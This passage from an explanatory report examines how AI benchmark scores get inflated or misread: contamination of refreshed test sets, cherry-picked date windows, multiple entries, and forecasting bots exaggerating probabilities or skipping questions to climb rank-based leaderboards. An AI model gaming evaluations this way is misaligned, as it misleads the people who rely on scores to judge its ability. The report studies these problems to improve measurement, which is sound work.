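A newly published question may have appeared before. Chen and colleagues warn that competition organizers are likely to reuse problems, so a contest held last week may include one that has been online for years. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that new text may also exist in earlier copies. For example, a July news story might repeat most of a June press release. Searching for exact matches would catch the simplest cases, but not a reworded problem.

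Developers can also train on large numbers of similar questions. Badertdinov and colleagues offer a public collection of 21,336 problems for training, produced by the same process that supplies SWE-rebench's test problems. The test problems are newer, but they have the same format and went through the same filters. Nous Research reports in *NousCoder-14B* that training a model on 24,000 coding problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 60.8% to 67.9%.

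Whether such a gain counts as gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that was trained on contest problems and can now solve more new ones has become better at contest programming. But if a buyer takes the score as a measure of programming in general, some of the gain may be misleading. New questions in the same format can't show whether it is, so the evaluator would have to test other kinds of programming too.

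The method also depends on knowing a model's training cutoff, which developers do not always publish. When they don't, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer but leaves fewer questions to test with. SWE-rebench also uses release dates, and marks a score in red if any of the problems predate the model's release.

That rule is hard to follow when people want scores as soon as a model comes out, because there are no newer questions yet. GPT-5.4, for example, has the date March 5, 2026 in its name, but its score comes from problems published in February. Its developer probably didn't train it on those problems in the few weeks before release, but outsiders can't be sure.

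*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people quickly copy new questions into other datasets and online discussions, where developers may collect them without realizing it. SWE-rebench publishes its leaderboard problems for download, which lets others check the results. However, each problem is then useful only for testing models that finished training before its publication.

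Al-Lawati and colleagues propose keeping the same questions and publishing them in an encoded form that models can answer but not learn from. This depends on translating the encoding accurately between very different models.

A developer can also choose which dates to report. Codestral's developer could have advertised 36.5% or 28.3%, depending on the period, and both would have been genuine LiveCodeBench scores. Reporting only the best period is a form of adaptive overfitting through the choice of questions, and it raises the reported score even without contamination or any change to the model. If a model can solve 60% of problems on average, and its developer tests it on four separate periods of 100 problems each, the best of the four scores will typically be about 65%.

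The remedy is to fix one test period in advance and use it for every model. To be fair to all, the period has to start after the latest training cutoff in the group. Jain and colleagues compared models on the 349 of their 511 problems published since September 2023. This excluded the months in which DeepSeek's scores looked inflated, but kept problems from September and October, before GPT-4o's cutoff. Starting later would have been fairer but left an even smaller test.

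Finally, the maintainers may stop adding questions. In July 2026 the latest version of LiveCodeBench included no problems from after April 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The problems Vals AI used for its September scores were therefore at least 16 months old, and developers could have trained recent models on all of them. LiveCodeBench had in effect become a fixed test, though There's An AI For That still described it as continuously refreshed. The leading scores of around 90% may well reflect real progress, but the dates of the problems are no longer evidence of that.

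### Comparing scores from different months

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test's January questions, and its successor scores 65% on the June questions. An older, unchanged model scores 60% in January and 50% in June, so the June questions are probably harder. The first model beats the older one by 10 points and the successor beats it by 15, so the successor is probably the better model despite its lower score.

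The older model is an anchor, a fixed point for comparing the two sets. The simplest correction adds its 10-point loss to the successor's June score of 65%, which gives 75% on the January questions. This fails near the top of the scale, where a model with 95% in June would get 105%. Using odds avoids the problem. The older model's odds of a correct answer were 60 to 40, or 1.5, in January and 50 to 50, or 1, in June, so they were 1.5 times as high in January. Multiplying the successor's June odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86, by 1.5 gives 2.79, or a score of about 74%.

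The correction adds uncertainty because it combines four scores, each partly a matter of luck. If each set had 100 questions and the models' mistakes were unrelated, the successor's 5-point advantage would have a standard error of almost 10 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points, so that the advantage could be distinguished from chance, would take about 1,500 questions in each set. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so somewhat fewer would be needed.

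SWE-rebench provides a real example. AI-Radar (2026) reported most of its results for January 2026, and eight entries appear in both that month's results and February's:

| Entry | January (48 problems) | February (57 problems) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
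| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

All eight went up, by an average of 14.6 points. The top score rose from 52.9% in January to 65.3% in February, even though the February leader had already been on the list in January. The February problems may have been easier. The maintainers also changed the test that month, by removing a limit of 80 steps per problem and giving models the function names mentioned above. The scores alone can't show how much each change contributed.

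The table also shows how much a model's estimated score depends on the choice of anchor. GPT-5.4 joined the leaderboard in March and scored 62.8% on the February problems. Subtracting Claude Code's gain gives it an estimated January score of 57.3%, which would have put it first. Subtracting GLM-5's gain instead gives 42.1%, below Kimi K2 Thinking. The average across all eight anchors is about 48%. Using several anchors is therefore much safer than using one, but maintainers often drop old models to save money. Dozens of earlier models on SWE-rebench have no score for February.

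An anchor can also mislead if it was trained on one of the two sets. In the first example, suppose the older model had memorized some of the January answers. Part of its fall to 50% would then come from losing that advantage, and the correction would overstate the successor's performance. A good anchor needs a training cutoff before both sets and must stay unchanged, which is easier to guarantee for a downloaded model than for one that a company can update on its servers.

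Maintainers can also keep some old questions, called anchor questions, in the new set. Any change in scores on those must come from the models. LiveBench has anchor questions automatically, because each monthly update replaces only a small part of the test. But repeated questions are the most likely to have leaked. If a newer model has memorized them, its scores on them will overstate its ability and make the new questions seem harder than they are. Keeping the anchor questions private reduces this risk but makes the results harder for others to check.

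Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can use both kinds of anchor at once. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The number a sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

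In the January and June example, assume that a is 1, that all the questions in a set are equally hard, and that the January difficulty is 0. The older model's 60% in January then corresponds to an ability of 0.41, and the first model's 70% to an ability of 0.85. Since the older model scored 50% in June, the June difficulty must equal its ability, 0.41. The successor's 65% on the June questions therefore gives it an ability of 1.02, which is higher than the first model's. This calculation is equivalent to the one using odds, but it extends easily to hundreds of models and questions.

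The two sets must share at least one question, or at least one model must have taken both. Otherwise, one could add 5 to every June ability and every June difficulty without changing any predicted score, and it would be impossible to tell from the data whether June's models were better than January's.

The research organization Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats each benchmark as a single question, with its own difficulty and slope, and uses a model's score on it in place of the probability P. Many older models have been tested only on benchmarks that are now saturated, and many newer ones only on harder benchmarks. Models tested on both kinds link the two groups, so the index can put all the models on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary.

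GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3 on this index, with an uncertainty range of 158.4 to 170.3. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scores 150.5, with a range of 147.4 to 157.3. The ranges don't overlap, so the newer model is clearly ahead. Kimi K2.7 Code, at 150.1, is indistinguishable from GPT-5 Pro. All three ranges extend much further up than down, probably because a nearly perfect benchmark score puts a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one.

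Hudson links benchmarks in a simpler way, with a rating based on wins and losses. When two models have scores on the same benchmark, the higher score counts as a win. Wins count for more on benchmarks that still separate the leading models, that many models have taken, and that developers still use. This avoids converting different scoring scales to a common one, but it ignores the size of each win, so a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 30 points. If two developers ran LiveCodeBench on different date windows, the model tested on the easier window could win for that reason alone.

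Epoch AI's method keeps the size of the differences, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at programming will get a different index value depending on which benchmarks it has taken. Neither method removes the effect of gaming from the scores it uses, so if a developer inflates a model's results on several benchmarks, the model's estimated ability also goes up.

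## Forecasting questions whose answers do not exist yet

A new question in a refreshed test set may still have an old answer online. Questions about the future, such as next month's inflation rate, avoid this weakness because their answers don't exist yet. If every forecast arrives before the event, neither training data nor a search engine can supply the result. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the best-known test of this kind, therefore claims that unresolved questions eliminate the risk of leaked data. That is true of the outcomes, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts, and luck has a large effect on the scores.

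### How the tests run

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute asks 500 yes/no questions in its ForecastBench test, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Software writes half of them from templates, using regularly updated data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One such question was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later.

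The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 70 cents, that price is in effect a forecast of a 70% chance.

The organizers choose the questions and record the market prices about ten days before the deadline. Teams download the questions and upload a probability for each. Software updates the scores every night as events are decided. A new model appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

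Forecasting questions resist gaming only if models answer by the deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) leaves three models out of its ForecastBench results because they would have answered late, when their search tools could have found the outcomes.

FutureX entrants submit answers every Wednesday, and the organizers release results about two weeks later. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes four levels of difficulty, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score. The first two are multiple-choice and the last two are open-ended. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* compares systems over three weeks in September 2026, but only on the multiple-choice levels, because it studies probability forecasts. A system could lead that comparison and still do badly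 on the open-ended levels, which make up 70% of the official score.

Prophet Arena takes its events from active prediction markets. Every model receives the same background material and makes forecasts at several scheduled times before the event is decided. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, or about 53 markets per event. A model that misjudges an event will probably get many of its markets wrong, so the results contain much less independent evidence than 72,136 unrelated markets would.

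### Honest forecasts and first place

ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (q − y)².

Here q is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecast of 100% scores 0 or 1, for an average of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected score is

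p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second is smallest when q equals p, so honest forecasts give the best score on average. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Forecasters competing for first place may do better by misreporting their beliefs. If a rival correctly forecasts 70%, a forecaster who answers 100% has a worse expected score (0.30 against 0.21) but beats the rival whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Answering 71% would win just as often, but a rival who expected that could answer 72%. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters competing for rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe (cited in Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, 2021).

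Exaggeration is much less effective over many unrelated questions. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who always answers 100% beats a rival who honestly answers 70% only if at least nine of them happen, which is about 15% of the time. With 100 events, the chance is below one in a thousand. But if all 100 outcomes depend on the same election, the forecaster is making one bet, and still wins 70% of the time.

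Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a system asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. It would have had the best chance of an outstanding score if it treated one result of the presidential election as certain. They don't know whether current models make such bets. Even if no developer intends it, a leaderboard with many overconfident models may rank first the one that happened to guess right.

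Human competitors do this. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball, who modeled the other entrants' likely forecasts as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A leader may prefer to take less risk. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls protecting a lead in a football prediction tournament by submitting more cautious probabilities for the last few games.

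Even when no one games a forecasting contest, the winner may not be the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated large tournaments and found that the winner was less likely than one might expect to be among the most accurate entrants.

MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to the standings. But if only the top few win prizes, forecasters still have a reason to gamble from the start. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) identified this problem in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus.

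Witkowski and colleagues prove that unless chance plays some part in choosing the winner, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning can be

½ × (1 + rival's Brier score − own Brier score).

In the 70% example, the honest forecaster has a 50% chance of winning against an honest rival. Answering 100% changes that chance to 54.5% if the event happens and 24.5% if it doesn't, for an average of 45.5%, so exaggerating no longer helps. The drawback is that a less accurate forecaster will often win.

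A second version holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster almost always wins. However, honest forecasting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only when news about one event would not change the forecasts for the others. Questions that depend on the same election violate that condition. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

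### Models, superforecasters and market prices

The best AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, a title first given to the top 2% of entrants in an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament. In the first round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for the best model, where lower is better (ForecastBench, 2025). By October 2025, the scores adjusted for question difficulty were 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

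In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, becoming the first AI system to do so.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024, while current systems answer different ones. To compare them, ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was, using the market's own error for market questions. The Institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

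Tournaments on Metaculus avoid the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions, a gap that could have been due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 it was 0.26 points, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

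These are specialized systems whose harnesses search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

Market prices are a harder standard to beat, but a model can score well by copying them. ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives entrants the recorded price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. This helped it lead the other models on market questions, including several newer ones. Copying a good forecast may be sensible in practice, but the resulting score is weak evidence of a model's own forecasting ability.

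ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that on August 11, 2026, a forecaster who copied the recorded prices would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's best system scored 76.6.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the prices they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for testing so many entries at once, none did significantly better than the prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both did significantly better when tested individually.

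ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the prices. The models' median index was 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with them, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the prices exactly.

Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench's market score already does this in part, since it subtracts the market's error on each question, but the published index hides the result. Dominus gives the calculation as

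Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where C is the market's average Brier score across all questions and d is the entrant's average difference from the market. For the superforecasters, d is −0.0173. They had 80.3 points in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The index fell because C rose as harder questions entered the pool.

### Many entries and skipped questions

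A developer can enter several variants of a system and advertise the best result, as developers can on leaderboards built on public votes. In ForecastBench's first round, the superforecasters' score had a 95% range of 0.076 to 0.116, so luck typically moves a score on about 500 questions by 0.01. If a developer entered 20 equally good variants and their luck was independent, the best would appear about 0.019 better than it was. That is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. In practice the gain would be smaller, because variants of one system tend to make similar forecasts.

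ForecastBench accepts at most three submissions per email, but developers can enter again in later rounds. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above superforecasters on its provisional leaderboard, but by April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but leads based partly on luck do tend to shrink as more questions resolve. By July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the same leaderboard, which covers only questions generated from data, and luck is a much less likely explanation for so many.

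Entrants can also improve an average Brier score by answering only easy questions. If each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 5% for all of them will average 0.0475 with no special insight into any of them. On questions as uncertain as a coin toss, the best possible average is 0.25. Dominus explains that ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills in missing forecasts as 50%.

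Metaculus compares each forecast with those of the other entrants and ranks bots by their total points. In spring 2026, one bot answered only 51 of 297 questions and finished 41st, though its average score would have put it in the top five. A strong bot therefore gives up points by skipping questions, but a bot can still gain by skipping those on which it is likely to do worse than its rivals.

### Past events posed as future ones

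Developers often don't want to wait for outcomes, so they run back-tests. They ask a model to forecast events that have already happened, using only information from before those events. This makes testing much faster, but the answers can leak again.

Search engines are one source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for older pages about 393 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles, for example, had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

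They then gave one model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its average Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that gave the answer or strong hints. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary back-test would be smaller.

Models may also remember the outcomes of past events. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This closed just 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events from before and after their training cutoffs.

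Harder recent questions could explain part of that gap, but Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answers, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because it rarely mentioned anything from after the date they were given.

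The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have a known answer in 2025 only if the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one back-test and 10% in another gave away the answer in a similar way.

For these reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on earlier claims of parity with superforecasters that relied on back-tests. One system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on past ForecastBench questions, but its live test covered only 64 markets and compared it with market prices, not superforecasters. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of web pages instead of the live web. This prevents later edits from leaking answers, but a model may still remember answers from its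 training data.

### Slow results and small samples

Live tests are slow to assess a new model. GPT-5 entered ForecastBench in the round of August 31, 2025, and could not appear on the leaderboard until October 20. A question about whether someone will set foot on Mars by 2030 may take years to resolve, so early rankings depend mostly on short-term forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus, and most of those will do little to separate good forecasters.

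Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave its own bots the same instructions and news source. The bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. Their 95% ranges, 7.2 to 15.5 and 5.1 to 12.1, overlap heavily even after almost 300 questions.

The comparison between professionals and bots used 99 questions and had a margin of error of 3.6 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions of the same kind. The harness can matter more than the choice of model. In fall 2025, the five best bots beat plain versions of their underlying models by 5 to 11 points per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

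Live trading contests have even fewer independent outcomes. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 launched in October 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks. Each model made many trades, but cryptocurrency prices tend to rise and fall together, so a few market movements could decide the ranking. Suppose luck typically moved each model's return by 30 percentage points. If the models had equal skill and independent luck, the winner would still finish, on average, about 38 points above the expected return. Borrowing to make larger bets also makes a model more likely to finish either first or last.

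In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) relays a company founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Another founder's system had beaten the stock market by 25%. Alexander notes that this could be luck, though the system had made similar gains on prediction markets. He believes both accounts, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

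Even a skilled trader needs a long record to rule out luck. If a trader's average yearly gain over the market is as large as the typical yearly swing from luck, the average takes about four years to reach two standard errors above zero.

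## Questions generated by a program

A program that generates questions can also compute the answers, so an evaluator can have thousands of new questions in seconds, whereas a forecasting test has to wait for events to determine its answers. But a developer can use the same program, or a similar one, to produce practice questions, and the evaluator can't detect this by generating more questions from that program.

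### How a generator works

A simple generator for arithmetic word problems has four parts:

- A template with blanks, such as "A customer buys p pens at q dollars each and r notebooks at s dollars each, and pays t dollars for delivery. What is the total?"
- Random values for the blanks, here whole numbers from 2 to 21.
- A solver that computes the answer, pq + rs + t.
- A difficulty setting, such as the number of different items the customer buys.

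If the program draws 3, 4, 5, 2 and 6, the answer is 12 + 10 + 6, or 28 dollars.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the school-math test, into templates. Each template lists the values allowed in each blank and any conditions they must meet, such as a total dividing evenly so that the answer is a whole number. The researchers checked that the original numbers still gave the original answer, and read ten samples from each template. After testing 25 models on 50 versions of each question, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

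Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, built problems from rules instead of existing questions. For arithmetic, their program picks some numbers, combines them with random operations, combines the results again, and describes each step in a sentence. More layers make the problem harder. If every operation has two inputs and there are d layers, counting the starting numbers as one, a problem has m = 2^(d − 1) starting numbers and m − 1 operations. With n possible numbers and k possible operations, the number of different problems is

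N = k^(m − 1) × n^m.

With ten numbers, six operations and four layers, the formula gives about 28 trillion possible problems. A developer who generated a million practice problems would have a 1 in 28 million chance of generating a particular test problem. But DyVal's easiest level has two layers, which gives 600 problems. Ignoring differences in wording, about a third of a 500-question test at that level would repeat problems from earlier in the test.

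### How models do on generated questions

In 2024, most models scored lower on new versions of GSM8K questions than on the 100 originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Scores fell more when the numbers were changed than when the names were. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, and argued that the models were imitating solutions they had seen and could not reason logically.

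The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than 3 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller drops. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, only four of the eight drops remained significant. They could explain the results of all but two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, without appealing to patterns learned in training.

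A generator therefore doesn't necessarily keep difficulty steady, even when it changes only names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to stay close to the original range but had to widen it a little to get enough valid versions of each question.

Newer models lose fewer points on generated questions. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still reported lower scores on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K for every model tested. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) translated the templates and tested dozens of open models in 15 languages. Overall, the models scored 3.1 points lower on the generated questions. In English the gap was 1.7 points, with a 95% range of −0.6 to 4.0, so there may have been no real drop.

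These were not the leading models, for which such questions are very easy. Enevoldsen and colleagues looked for faulty templates by examining every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong answer.

DyVal's early results also need careful interpretation. GPT-4 did best on its seven tasks, and scores mostly fell as the problems got harder. Three smaller models that had done very well on existing benchmarks, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B, scored zero on every task. Zhu and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of contamination or poor training data. But some of the tasks could only be answered true or false, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of zero suggests that these models failed to give a usable answer in the required format, which is weak evidence of whether they had memorized other tests.

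### Millions of questions, one procedure

The pen-and-notebook template has five blanks with 20 possible values each, which makes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different questions. If a developer's model has memorized the answers to 10,000 of them, a test of 100 random questions would include, on average, 0.3 memorized questions. To cover half the test on average, the model would have to memorize 1.6 million answers.

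The model doesn't need to memorize any of the 3.2 million questions, because the formula pq + rs + t answers them all. Generating questions prevents a model from recalling particular ones, but a developer can still train the model on the generator until it learns the procedure.

New questions from the same templates can't reveal that a model has practiced on those templates. Suppose a test has 50 templates and a model can solve 30 of them, for a score of 60%. Its developer generates practice questions from the other 20 until the model can solve those too. The score rises to 100% and stays there however many new numbers the evaluator draws, even if the model is no better at other math problems. GSM1k could detect inflated scores on GSM8K because its problems were newly written, rather than old problems with new numbers.

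A model may need very little practice to score much higher on generated problems. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 generated problems for each of two tasks, drawn from the three easier levels, and tested it on the hardest level. One task was to decide whether the arrows in a network lead from one point to another. Before training, GPT-3.5 answered "true" every time and scored 50%. After training, it scored 97%. On the other task, working backward from a conclusion to its premises, its score rose from 55% to 85%.

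The small number of templates also limits how much an honest evaluator can learn. Enevoldsen and colleagues used 100 templates with 20 versions of each, and a typical score had a standard error of 2.3 points. They calculated that adding unlimited versions would reduce that error by less than 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of templates. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. Their 2,000 generated questions per language were about as informative as 213 separately written ones.

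### Practice in unlimited supply

Developers don't have to write their own practice generators. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released a free library of more than 100, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each comes with a program that checks answers. The library is openly meant for training, by a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

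1. The generator produces a problem.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. The checker scores the answer.
4. Training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

The generator can also raise the difficulty as the model improves. In one experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backward. They started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever the model's success rate passed 70%. This model learned faster and ended up better at the task than one that practiced on words of all lengths from the start.

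Stojanovski and colleagues write that generating problems in this way removes concerns about memorization. That is largely true of individual answers, but the library also makes it easy to train on questions from a test's generator. According to *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), the library includes a version of GSM-Symbolic. Anyone can therefore use it to produce practice questions from that test's templates.

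Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that models could memorize their templates too. They recommend generating new versions of the questions at the time of testing, which guards against leaked questions but not against memorized templates. Keeping the templates secret would help more, although a developer who had seen a few sample questions could probably reconstruct templates as simple as the one for pens and notebooks.

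### The case of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Developers can build a generator even for a test that people wrote by hand and kept private. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish.

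*ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could prepare for such a test anyway. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them. Software checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this process can produce millions of puzzles. The private puzzles are similar in kind to the public ones, so after enough practice most of them would closely resemble something the model had already solved. The model would then have much less to work out during the test.

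Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation's report on its annual competition, that leading models now overfit both tests in this broader sense, "accidentally or intentionally". They can't tell which, or how many points the overfitting adds.

Their main evidence comes from the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent colors as digits, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colors, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. If it had picked two different colors at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

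This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on material about ARC. But an ordinary web crawl would collect such material, because hundreds of the puzzles have been online since 2019, along with code and papers that use the same colors. Gemini 3's knowledge of the color code doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, let alone that it set out to raise the model's score. It also doesn't show that the score was inflated, since a model that recognizes the format may still have to work out each new rule. The evidence is also limited to one example from one model.

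The Foundation's 2025 competition offers better evidence that generated puzzles can help on private ones. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on generated puzzles and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ahead of 17% for the runner-up. But its system also trained on each puzzle's examples during the test, so generated practice explains only part of the result. At 24%, the system was also still far from covering every kind of puzzle.

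Evaluators could learn a little more by changing which color each digit stands for, so that 3 no longer meant green. If a model's score fell, the model had probably been relying on the familiar format. If the score didn't fall, the model could still have practiced the underlying rules, so evaluators still couldn't tell whether practice had inflated the score.

### When practice builds a real ability

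One reply is that learning a whole family of problems is a real ability. A model that can answer all 3.2 million pen-and-notebook questions can work out the cost of an order, and learning to do that is no more cheating than learning long division. Researchers train game-playing agents on generated levels for this reason. *DiscoGen* (2026) explains that practice on a wide range of levels teaches an agent to play new ones instead of memorizing a few.

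Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure, as with practice on contest programming. GSM-Symbolic is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and the ARC-AGI tests how well a model handles unfamiliar rules. Training a model on millions of similar puzzles makes the rules familiar, so its ARC-AGI score could rise without any improvement in that ability.

Researchers can find out whether practice has built a general ability by testing models on families of problems deliberately unlike the public ones. If it has, scores should rise on those problems too. The ARC Prize Foundation now advises benchmark designers to make their private sets different in kind from any public examples.

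Stojanovski and colleagues ran small experiments of this sort. They trained two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on some families of generated problems and tested them on others, including GSM8K and a harder math benchmark called MATH:

| Model | Practiced on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Algorithm problems | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Algorithm problems | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
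| Qwen2.5-3B | Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Generated math | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generated math | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Generated math | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generated math | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% |

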